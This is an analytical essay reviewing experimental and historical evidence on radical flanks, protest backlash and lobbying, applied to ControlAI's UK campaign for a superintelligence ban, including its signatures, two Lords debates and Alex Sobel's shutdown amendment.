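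Radical aims did almost nothing for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, they had no significant effect on any attitude toward it. In the animal rights experiment, people identified somewhat more with the moderate group but did not support it more. Radical aims hurt the group that held them. Support for the first animal rights group was 4.46 when it wanted better farm conditions and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals. Radical tactics caused a smaller drop, from 3.94 to 2.99.

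This separation matters for AI because ControlAI and MIRI combine a radical aim with conventional tactics, such as emails, meetings and books. If the results carried over, their demand for a ban would make them less popular without much helping or harming a think tank that wants a reporting law. That would support neither da Rui and Fournes's hope that radicals widen the window for everybody nor Levin's fear that they make it harder for others to be heard.

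The results may not carry over to AI advocacy. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast more likely, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments don't show how the moderates would have done alone. Levin is worried about busy officials, who may know that two AI groups share staff or donors and judge them together.

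### When protest backfires

In other experiments, extreme protest actions such as blocking highways and vandalising property reduced support for the movement. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports this result in all six of its experiments, which covered causes from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In five, people who reacted badly to the protest also tended to support the cause itself less. The six experiments had 3,399 participants altogether, according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia.

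Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2022 experiments, and the two sets of results are compatible because a group that blocks a road can lose support for itself while making a more polite group look better. The results of different studies differ more on support for the cause. The 2022 experiments found no loss of support for climate policies. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme protests lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax, and that more extreme protests lowered it further. It also found no benefit to a moderate group.

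Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider climate movement. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes an experiment in which 485 people in Britain read about protests over a university's food. A violent fringe made the moderate protesters more popular, but in a follow-up experiment it only made the radicals less popular. The most consistent finding is the damage to the radicals, while the benefit to moderates is small and sometimes absent.

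All these experiments rely on short descriptions, usually of invented groups. Real campaigns last for months, and people learn about them from newspapers that may dislike them.

### What happened with Just Stop Oil?

In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after. Ostarek and colleagues reported in a scientific journal in 2024 that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

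The protests probably caused only part of that rise. On the researchers' scales, awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by an average of 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the total increase of 0.06. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may account for some of the rest. It could also have affected the link between awareness and support, since people who follow climate news would have heard more about both the protests and the conference.

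Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. Social Change Lab attributes this rise to the conference. The protests may have made a moderate organisation slightly more popular, but there is no sign that they moved the Overton window by making stronger climate policies more acceptable.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed the group over three years. Just Stop Oil got more newspaper coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but much of it was about disruption and crime. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 7 percent could say roughly what it wanted, which was for the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Many people thought it wanted to end all use of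 fossil fuels immediately.

Public opinion on new oil and gas licences moved against Just Stop Oil's position in summer 2023 but had moved back by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government's arguments about energy security caused the temporary shift, mostly among its own voters. After Labour won power and banned new licences, Just Stop Oil claimed success and ended its protests. Nobody can say whether Labour would have taken a different position without the group. The protests seem to have brought attention to the issue. Newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in articles about Just Stop Oil. But in the months when the group was most prominent, coverage focused on the protests themselves.

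Just Stop Oil is almost the reverse of ControlAI, which asks politely for something drastic. Just Stop Oil's main demand was one that a major party could adopt, but its tactics, such as blocking roads, made it so unpopular that only 16 percent of the public viewed it favourably. Its record is therefore much more useful for judging disruptive protest than for judging ControlAI's approach.

A German study suggests that any benefit to moderates may be brief. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked traffic, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised demonstrations. In the 30 days after coverage of the radicals increased, news articles became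 more favourable to the moderates. So did comments by readers of left-leaning outlets, but comments by readers of right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Over longer periods the benefits disappeared. If AI advocates need votes from both parties, a positive average effect could hide a loss of support among the people they still have to persuade.

### Asking for too much first

The popular version of the window also resembles the door-in-the-face technique in psychology. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. Everyone refused, but half agreed when the researchers then asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Among students who heard only the smaller request, 17 percent agreed.

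Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated this experiment in Europe and published very similar results in 2021. But a 2012 review by Thomas Feeley and colleagues, covering 35 years of such experiments, found that the technique had only a small effect on whether people agreed, and no reliable effect on whether they then did what they had promised.

The usual explanation is that the person asking seems to concede something, so the other person feels obliged to do the same. In another of Cialdini's experiments, the technique stopped working when a different person made the second request. So if ControlAI asks an MP for a ban and a think tank later asks for a reporting law, this research gives no reason to expect the think tank to benefit. ControlAI itself mostly makes the milder request first. MIRI, which asks for both a worldwide halt and an "off-switch", fits the technique better, though lawmakers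 negotiate for a living and may recognise it.

### Advocates do not control the window

Anyone who plans to move the window has to predict not only how the first listeners will react, but also how journalists will shorten the message, which weak point opponents will attack, and whether allies will defend it or keep their distance. Just Stop Oil chose a fairly precise demand, but hardly anyone learned what it was. A Conservative minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", although Labour's leader had called the group pathetic. Slow Boring argues that Trump's language about immigrants pushed people the other way, making Democrats and independents more favourable to immigration.

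Success stories make this look easier than it is, because it is simple to explain afterwards how a slogan changed what people found acceptable, while most slogans disappear and nobody studies them. The same doubt applies to advocates who keep quiet about extinction now and hope to raise it when the public is ready, since they too are relying on a forecast of how opinion will change. This uncertainty is a better argument against elaborate plans than against any particular demand.

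Advocates have even less control over people who act violently in the name of their cause. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, the suspect had written online about extinction risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, who reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

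Many social media users celebrated the attack, while people in AI safety condemned it. The attack also intensified their argument over Leicht's warning against building a mass movement. Transformer suggests that the attack may instead have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm without giving frightened people anything useful to do. Climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking a matching rise in violence against oil executives, which is some evidence that frightening messages alone don't lead people to commit attacks.

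Violent language can hurt advocates even when nobody acts on it. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Recordings had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the wording.

Simpson and colleagues expect radicals to do the most harm when opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. PauseAI condemned the attack partly to prevent this. AI groups may find this harder to prevent than climate groups do, because the suspect seems to have shared their central belief. According to Berglund and colleagues, 82 percent of people in Britain already considered climate change important, whatever they thought of Just Stop Oil. Someone who first hears about extinction risk in a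 report of a firebombing has no prior opinion about its importance. Governments can also use the misconduct of a few to restrict everybody, as British ministers did when they cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws against protest.

Lawmakers could still call for a ban after the attack, and more than 70 British MPs and peers did so five months later. The attack's effect on undecided lawmakers is harder to detect. In Granovetter's model, frightening one legislator like D would be enough to lose a campaign seven signatures, even if the other six people had never heard of the attack.

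## What does research on lobbying show about changing legislators' positions?

Studies of radical groups mostly measure public opinion, but legislators also have to consider their parties, their donors and their limited time. Political scientists have run a number of experiments on legislators directly. In a typical one, researchers randomly choose which legislators a real advocacy group will contact, then compare how those legislators and the rest act. Any difference is probably due to the contact. Without random selection, researchers couldn't tell whether lobbyists change legislators' minds or just visit the ones who already agree. Most of these experiments took place in American state legislatures, and none dealt with extinction risk.

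### Getting the meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted members of Congress to cosponsor, or publicly add their names to, a bill banning a chemical. CREDO emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. CREDO told only a third of the offices that the visitors were donors. It told the rest that they were constituents.

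Of the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5 percent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of the rest. The donor label had much less effect on whether the visitors got any meeting (48 percent against 43 percent), so it mainly helped them meet more senior people. Nobody knows whether this helped the bill. Only nine legislators cosponsored it during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, and they included several whose offices never answered CREDO's emails.

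ControlAI plans to brief every member of Congress within three to six months. If the 2.4 percent rate applied to all 435 House offices, about ten would offer a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff. CREDO sent each office no more than two emails and made no phone calls, so a persistent campaign should do better. British and Canadian lawmakers also seem easier to reach, since ControlAI has met many of them. But in Washington it would probably spend most of its time with junior staff, while companies that donate heavily meet lawmakers and senior staff.

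The experiment gives some support to people who want to build their standing first, because a few words about the visitors changed who agreed to see them. But it tested the effect of money, and a reputation for expertise or moderation may not have the same effect.

### What a briefing can do

The experiment most like a ControlAI briefing took place in the lower house of a southern American state. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, arranged for a staffer from the legislature's veterans caucus to brief 76 legislators individually on bills to help military veterans. Zelizer randomly chose four of the 16 bills for each legislator's briefing. The staffer explained what each bill would change and what it would cost, and made clear that the caucus had not endorsed it. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others.

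The staffer seems to have done more than tell legislators that the bills existed. The briefings had about the same effect whether or not a bill later reached a vote, though everyone in the chamber would have noticed the bills that did. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and legislators briefed on that bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns against generalising from one bill chosen afterwards, but the result suggests that better-informed legislators also notice a proposal's faults. A good briefing on superintelligence could likewise convince an MP of the danger but leave them doubtful about a ban.

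The briefings mainly affected legislators who already supported the bill's sponsor often, and made little difference to those who rarely had. This finding is less secure than the main one because Zelizer could not randomise who agreed with whom. A lawmaker who generally dislikes regulating business will still dislike it after hearing that AI is dangerous, and may look harder for another solution. This holds even if, as Alfour might reply, everybody is predisposed to support survival.

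Information can also change what a government does. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention. They randomly invited about half to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned officials to ask whether their towns were sending such letters. In the uninvited group, 32 percent of towns were. Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent the letters by about 10 percentage points.

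Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised the chance of adoption by about four percentage points on average. This smaller figure is more relevant to a campaign, which also has to approach people who never turn up. Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and not obviously controversial, and a mayor could adopt it without a vote in a national parliament. In a separate experiment, they showed Brazilian officials findings from studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials changed their estimates of how well such programmes work, but about a quarter did not.

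### When the briefing comes from a lobbyist

The veterans caucus belonged to the legislature, and the mayors' own association organised their session. ControlAI's staff, by contrast, are outsiders who want something from lawmakers. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with outside lobbyists, none of which found an effect.

| Experiment | What the lobbyist did | Public support measured | Comparison group | Lobbied group |
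|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans bills, 2016 | Met legislators in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Two education programmes, 2016 | Emailed a research summary | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| The same programmes, 2017 | Emailed and posted a summary | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | Emailed economic forecasts | Tweeting | 0% | 0% |

The first experiment is the most relevant to ControlAI. It took place in the same legislature as Zelizer's earlier study, and the lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had interned there and knew many of the members. He met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimate that he lowered support by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −5 and +3 points, which includes a small benefit but not one as large as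 Zelizer's staffer had achieved the year before.

In that experiment, a legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan insider more than a lobbyist. This may well be true, but the raw percentages overstate the experiment's evidence for it. By chance, the staffer had more often discussed two bills that were already popular. Adjusting for this cuts the staffer's effect to 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is not clearly different from zero. The gap between staffer and lobbyist could also be due to chance. Zelizer's earlier study is better evidence that insiders can persuade legislators.

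The three email experiments are weaker evidence about a face-to-face campaign. In two of them, the lobbyist asked all the legislators to tweet but sent the research summary to only some, so the results show only that adding the summary had no effect. In the last one, nobody in either group tweeted, perhaps because legislators did not find the hashtag useful. Camp and colleagues also point out that the lobbyists got involved late, when the content of the bills was largely settled.

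One lobbying experiment did find a sizeable effect. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues describe how a lobbying firm approached offices in a state legislature about an education item in the budget. According to Camp and colleagues, taking a legislator's staffer to dinner raised the legislator's public support by 12 percentage points, while making the case in the capitol building had no reliable effect. Grose and colleagues think people listen more openly in a social setting. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, by Sadhwani, Lopez and colleagues, discloses that Lopez is a partner in the lobbying firm. That connection probably made a realistic test possible, but a lobbying firm also benefits from evidence that lobbying works.

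Personal relationships take time to build, and an organisation like CeSIA is well placed to build them because it meets the same officials repeatedly. The evidence is mixed on Segerie's advice that policymakers should hear a message several times. Zelizer found that legislators responded to repeated messages. But in the education experiments, legislators who received the research summary on a programme in both years tweeted support for it 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for those who never received it. Each figure is based on 85 pairings of a legislator with a programme, so the difference is a single tweet.

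### Letters, calls and polls from voters

Legislators seem to pay more attention to people who can vote for them. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports a Michigan experiment in which constituents phoned randomly chosen state legislators about a bill. Legislators who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Bergan had earlier tested emails from the public to legislators in New Hampshire and called their effect "substantial", according to Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, but calls from constituents may have had one.

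This supports da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI, who doubt that briefings work unless voters also write in, and the part of ControlAI's plan that asks the public to contact lawmakers. But ControlAI hopes to generate about 40,000 responses per appeal, and large numbers of similar emails may influence a legislator less than a few phone calls. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that groups can now produce 10,000 emails for about the same cost as 100, so legislators can learn little from the number of emails about how much voters care. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post recommending the tactic, guesses that it works about as well in other democracies, but notes that members of Congress represent many more people than state legislators do and get more mail.

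Legislators can learn what their constituents want from polls as well as from letters. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They then sent half of the state's legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. So some legislators had been voting against local opinion because they did not know what it was.

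ControlAI takes opinion polls to its briefings. The New Mexico result suggests using separate figures for each MP's constituency, though this risks showing some MPs that their voters oppose a ban. A climate study by Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. They sent local politicians in six Western countries different invitations to a webinar on climate solutions, and some invitations included data on local opinion. An earlier version of the study found that these data did not raise interest on average. Among US politicians who received the data, however, interest and willingness to commit to a policy rose with constituents' support for climate action.

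ControlAI also expects supporters to influence their colleagues, but the evidence for this is mixed. Coppock's *Information Spillovers* (2016) reanalysed the New Mexico experiment to allow for legislators influencing each other. This nearly doubled the estimated effect, but Coppock later had to correct a coding error in the analysis. Zelizer writes that Coppock's work does not show any consequential influence between legislators with similar views. Zelizer's own experiments do find influence between legislators who share an office suite, who are often friends from neighbouring districts. If friendship explains this influence, asking each supporter to introduce a colleague, as ControlAI does, is more promising than a long public list of names.

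### An experiment with emails about AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports a test of messages about AI itself. In late 2021, the researchers and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with a webinar invitation. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. The researchers also varied whether the email stressed economic and geopolitical effects or social and ethical ones. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank.

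Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage than the comparison group, and emails offering factual expertise did equally well. Social themes worked as well as economic ones among legislators of both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, which fits Alfour's view that many lawmakers are open to the subject but haven't heard much about it.

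"Engaging" meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. This is a better measure than counting opened emails, since an assistant may open a message only to delete it, and some email programs register an opening automatically. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, since someone may click out of curiosity or to see what an opponent is saying. A relative increase can also sound large when few people are involved. If 3 percent of the comparison group had engaged, a 30 percent increase would bring the figure to just under 4 percent.

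Research on other issues shows why attention and support should be measured separately. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials on drug policy, but the emails went to lawmakers already known as champions of the issue. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. A moving account of human extinction might similarly get an MP's attention but make the MP less likely to support the proposal.

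Schiff and Schiff did not test a message about extinction, and they ran their experiment a year before ChatGPT came out, when few legislators had firm opinions on AI. Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to study whether AI policy, which had looked bipartisan, was becoming a partisan issue. If it has become one, the finding that both parties respond alike may be out of date.

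### Lobbying as help for allies

Organisations spend more than $3 billion a year on lobbying Congress, according to Camp and colleagues, which seems odd if lobbyists rarely change anyone's mind. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff explained this by arguing that lobbyists mostly give free help to legislators who already share their aims. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for. If a lobbyist does the research, drafts an amendment and finds out which colleagues might vote for it, a friendly legislator can get more done on that issue in the same number of hours. Hall and Deardorff called this help a legislative subsidy. It is no use to a legislator who opposes the goal or has no interest in it, so lobbyists spend most of their time with allies.

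If this theory is right, many of the experiments measured the wrong effect. They counted how many legislators changed their public position, but a subsidy makes existing supporters work harder. A lobbyist who spends months helping one committee chair rewrite a bill might have great influence without gaining the bill any cosponsors.

The theory suggests that ControlAI's help with Alex Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdowns may have been more useful than many signatures. Signatures would still be useful for finding lawmakers who might accept that kind of help. Think tanks already provide it when they draft regulation for officials who want it. But helping allies can't replace persuasion when there are very few allies. Almost no lawmakers were working on a ban before ControlAI's briefings, so it may have to persuade lawmakers before it can help them.

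### Why the status quo usually wins

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues, chosen at random from those on which people lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002, and published the results in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). On about 60 percent of the issues, policy did not change in four years. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because rich and poor organisations often fought on the same side.

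People who defend an existing policy have an advantage because they can win by stopping a bill at any stage, while its supporters have to get it through every stage. Opponents can also raise doubts about what a new law would do. AI companies have this advantage today because building superintelligence is legal. Advocates would have it if they were defending a ban or reporting law that had already passed, which fits Levin's ratchet.

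*Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, puts 60 percent confidence in the claim that the balance of lobbying for and against a proposal influences the outcome. It judges that a group which lobbies more than its opponents is slightly more likely to win, but rates the evidence as considerably worse than in other areas of social science. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation* examined letters and lobbying on climate bills in California and found that groups with few resources could be effective even when others lobbied. The study did not randomise the letters, so these groups may have chosen to write about bills that already had good prospects.

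### Do organised groups outweigh the public?

A well-known 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page challenges ControlAI's expectation that public concern will push governments towards a ban. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes and people near the top tenth of incomes, and with the positions of major interest groups. The views of the richer group and the positions of interest groups both helped to predict the outcome. After accounting for these, they found that the views of people on middle incomes had almost no effect.

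Critics of Gilens and Page replied that people with middle and high incomes usually want the same thing, so it is hard to separate their influence statistically. Omar Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence by ordinary citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two income groups agreed on about 90 percent of the policy questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle group 47 percent. On this evidence, the government often does what ordinary people want, though this doesn't show that their preferences cause its decisions.

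This criticism weakens the claim that the public is powerless more than it weakens the finding about organised groups. That finding is also uncertain, because groups may choose to support proposals that are likely to pass anyway. In AI policy, a ban could be popular in polls and still fail against organised opposition. Gilens and Page found that even when about 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government made it less than half the time.

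### From veterans bills to a global ban

The table compares the steps of a campaign like ControlAI's with the nearest evidence.

| Step | Nearest evidence | Why it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Get a meeting | Kalla and Broockman: donors met more senior people | It tested donations, not persistence or expertise |
| Explain the danger | Zelizer: cosponsoring rose by about 5 points | A trusted insider gave the briefings, and the bills had little opposition |
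| Win public support as an outsider | Camp and colleagues: no effect; *Social Lobbying*: 12 points after a dinner | These were routine state matters that legislators already understood |
| Get voters to make contact | Bergan: support 11 to 12 percent more likely after a call | A member of a national parliament may receive far more messages |
| Turn knowledge into policy | Hjort and colleagues: about 10 points among mayors who attended | A mayor could adopt this cheap policy without a national vote |
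| Turn national laws into a worldwide ban | No experiment | Other governments have to agree |

Experiments directly support both explaining an issue and getting voters to call, at least for modest bills. The evidence for the later steps is by analogy. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on something as prominent as Obama's health care law. A ban on superintelligence would be at least as prominent by the time it came to a vote. Party leaders would have taken sides, companies would have warned about the cost, and an MP would have heard so many arguments that one more briefing might make no difference.

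Even if real, an effect of the size Zelizer found would not produce a majority. In a House of Commons with 650 members, an extra 5.4 percentage points is about 35 MPs. That is enough to get a subject debated and to show nervous colleagues that they would not be alone, but passing a law against the government's wishes takes more than 300 votes. A briefing campaign therefore needs something else to multiply its early gains, such as a crisis, an election or party leaders changing their minds.

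These limits matter less for advocates of small steps, because a reporting duty, like the bills in the experiments, is technical, fairly cheap and unlikely to interest most voters. A think tank that gives legislative staff accurate information about such a bill can reasonably hope to gain some support, especially among legislators already inclined to agree. But none of the experiments tracked whether a small law led to a stronger one, which is the most important claim of the incremental strategy.

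The experiments could also underestimate the effect of ControlAI's meetings, because every legislator in them already knew what a veteran was and roughly why one might deserve help. An MP who has never heard that leading scientists fear extinction has much more to learn from a 45-minute meeting. A little under half of the lawmakers ControlAI met went on to sign its statement, but without a comparison group, we don't know how many would have signed after a single email.

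ControlAI could test whether its briefings lead lawmakers to speak out in countries where it has only just started. It can't brief a whole parliament at once, so it could randomly choose which half to brief first and compare the two halves before starting on the second. With about 300 lawmakers in each half, and a tenth of them speaking out without a briefing, it could reliably detect an increase of about eight percentage points. Lawmakers in the two halves would talk to each other, which would make the difference harder to detect. ControlAI could reduce this problem by randomly assigning whole groups of close colleagues to one half or the other, but it could then reliably detect only larger effects.

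## What has ControlAI's campaign achieved with lawmakers?

Nobody has run an experiment of this kind on ControlAI's briefings, so the best evidence is what lawmakers have signed, said and proposed since the campaign began. ControlAI supplied most of the figures, but Parliament's records cover the debates and bills.

### How ControlAI got 125 signatures

In December 2024 ControlAI started writing to British parliamentarians. It had no contacts in Parliament and about three full-time staff to brief those who replied. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that the number of supporters passed 100 a year later. They included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly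 between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and had no vote at Westminster.

The campaign gained about eight signatures a month in its first year, but only about five a month between mid-December and early May. The MP Alex Sobel still put the total at just over 125 in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, which he wrote for PoliticsHome shortly before September. The most willing people may have already signed, or ControlAI's staff may have been spending more time getting supporters to act. The signatures have not snowballed in the way Alfour expected in early 2026.

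The statement ends with a call for the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained in a Lords debate that ministers had stalled on the promise, and one of his reasons was that the uncertainty was bad for business. Signatories may therefore have wanted binding regulation for quite different reasons.

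ControlAI reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of 48.5 percent. If each of 160 meetings had been with a different lawmaker who did not yet support the campaign, they would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come from elsewhere. The real number from meetings may be lower, since the meeting count includes a briefing for the prime minister's office. The conversion rate excludes anyone who signed by email or just before a meeting. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents led directly to between five and ten signatures. That leaves about 40 people who probably signed after an email from ControlAI or after hearing from a colleague.

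More than a third of the signatories seem to have signed without a briefing. This helps a small organisation, because emails take little effort to send. But it also suggests that some lawmakers found the statement easy to accept, and that some who signed after a meeting might have signed without one. The share of briefed lawmakers who signed is also a poor guide to how Parliament as a whole would respond, because lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who ignore the email. Andrea (2026), a progress report by ControlAI's chief executive, says the British campaign began with unsolicited messages to all lawmakers. About 7 percent of Westminster's roughly 1,400 members signed.

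Constituents' emails produced signatures at a much lower rate than meetings did. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 messages, or at least 1,000 for each signature they produced directly, while ControlAI needed about two meetings per signature. The emails may also have made some MPs more willing to meet, which the estimate would not count. Still, the low rate fits the view that legislators learn little from large numbers of messages that take little effort to send.

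### Two debates in the House of Lords

ControlAI's supporters secured two debates in January 2026. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for help with his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

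Some other speakers had different worries. Baroness Kidron talked mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, was sceptical of the excitement about human-level AI and warned about power cuts. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and described the work of the AI Security Institute. He did not mention extinction or accept any of Fairfax's requests.

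The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened it and also thanked ControlAI. Ten members spoke besides the minister (Hansard, 2026). Five broadly supported a moratorium and five were doubtful or opposed.

Most of the doubters took the danger seriously. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but thought it impossible in the short term because President Trump would obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, who had discussed the question with colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce one. Lord Markham worried that if the West stopped alone, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. So even among peers interested enough to attend, informing them about the risk was not enough to win support for ControlAI's remedy.

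The doubters also used the debate to propose smaller measures. Tarassenko wanted the government to consider requiring companies to allow safety testing of their models, which is now voluntary. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. In this debate, at least, a call for a moratorium did not stop people from discussing modest regulation. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not commit to any of these proposals and said she could not speculate about legislation before the government announced it.

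Some of the speeches appear to share a source. On 8 January Lord Goldsmith warned against "scrambling for retroactive solutions". Three weeks later Baroness Foster, who thanked ControlAI for its support, warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes". Goldsmith and Lord Clement-Jones both cited an admission by the head of Anthropic that people may understand only 3 percent of how AI systems work. Campaigners often supply notes for speeches, a kind of free help that Hall and Deardorff called a legislative subsidy. Similar speeches from several peers therefore don't show that each reached the same view independently.

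The speeches also made ControlAI's support sound stronger than it was. Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, then listed a ban on superintelligence among its proposals. Goldsmith said many parliamentarians had called for a prohibition. A listener could easily have concluded that more than 100 lawmakers wanted a ban, though the statement they signed did not ask for one. Camrose, who had signed it, asked in the first debate for an agreed definition of human-level AI, better international coordination and more work on alignment.

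Both debates were Questions for Short Debate, in which one member questions the government, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies. There was no vote, and neither debate bound anyone to act. Still, civil servants had to prepare answers about superintelligence, and campaigners can now quote what ministers said. According to lgonza, a committee of MPs has also approved a debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on the risks of advanced AI.

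### The power to shut down AI

On 18 March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the support of 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of the AI systems running in it, in an emergency where AI was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, seriously damage national security or harm people on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of these emergencies, including superintelligence.

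The amendment would have required less than its nickname, the "kill switch", suggests. The text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* says that regulations "may" give a minister these powers, so the government could have accepted the amendment without ever making the regulations. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition covers systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

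An amendment to a government bill is more likely to become law than a backbencher's own bill, because the government will find time to pass its own bill. But the government can usually defeat an amendment it dislikes. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs rejected another new clause, for a register of states that threaten British cyber security, by 258 votes to 151. Sobel's clause was not in the bill when it went to the Lords, and he urged peers to take up the idea.

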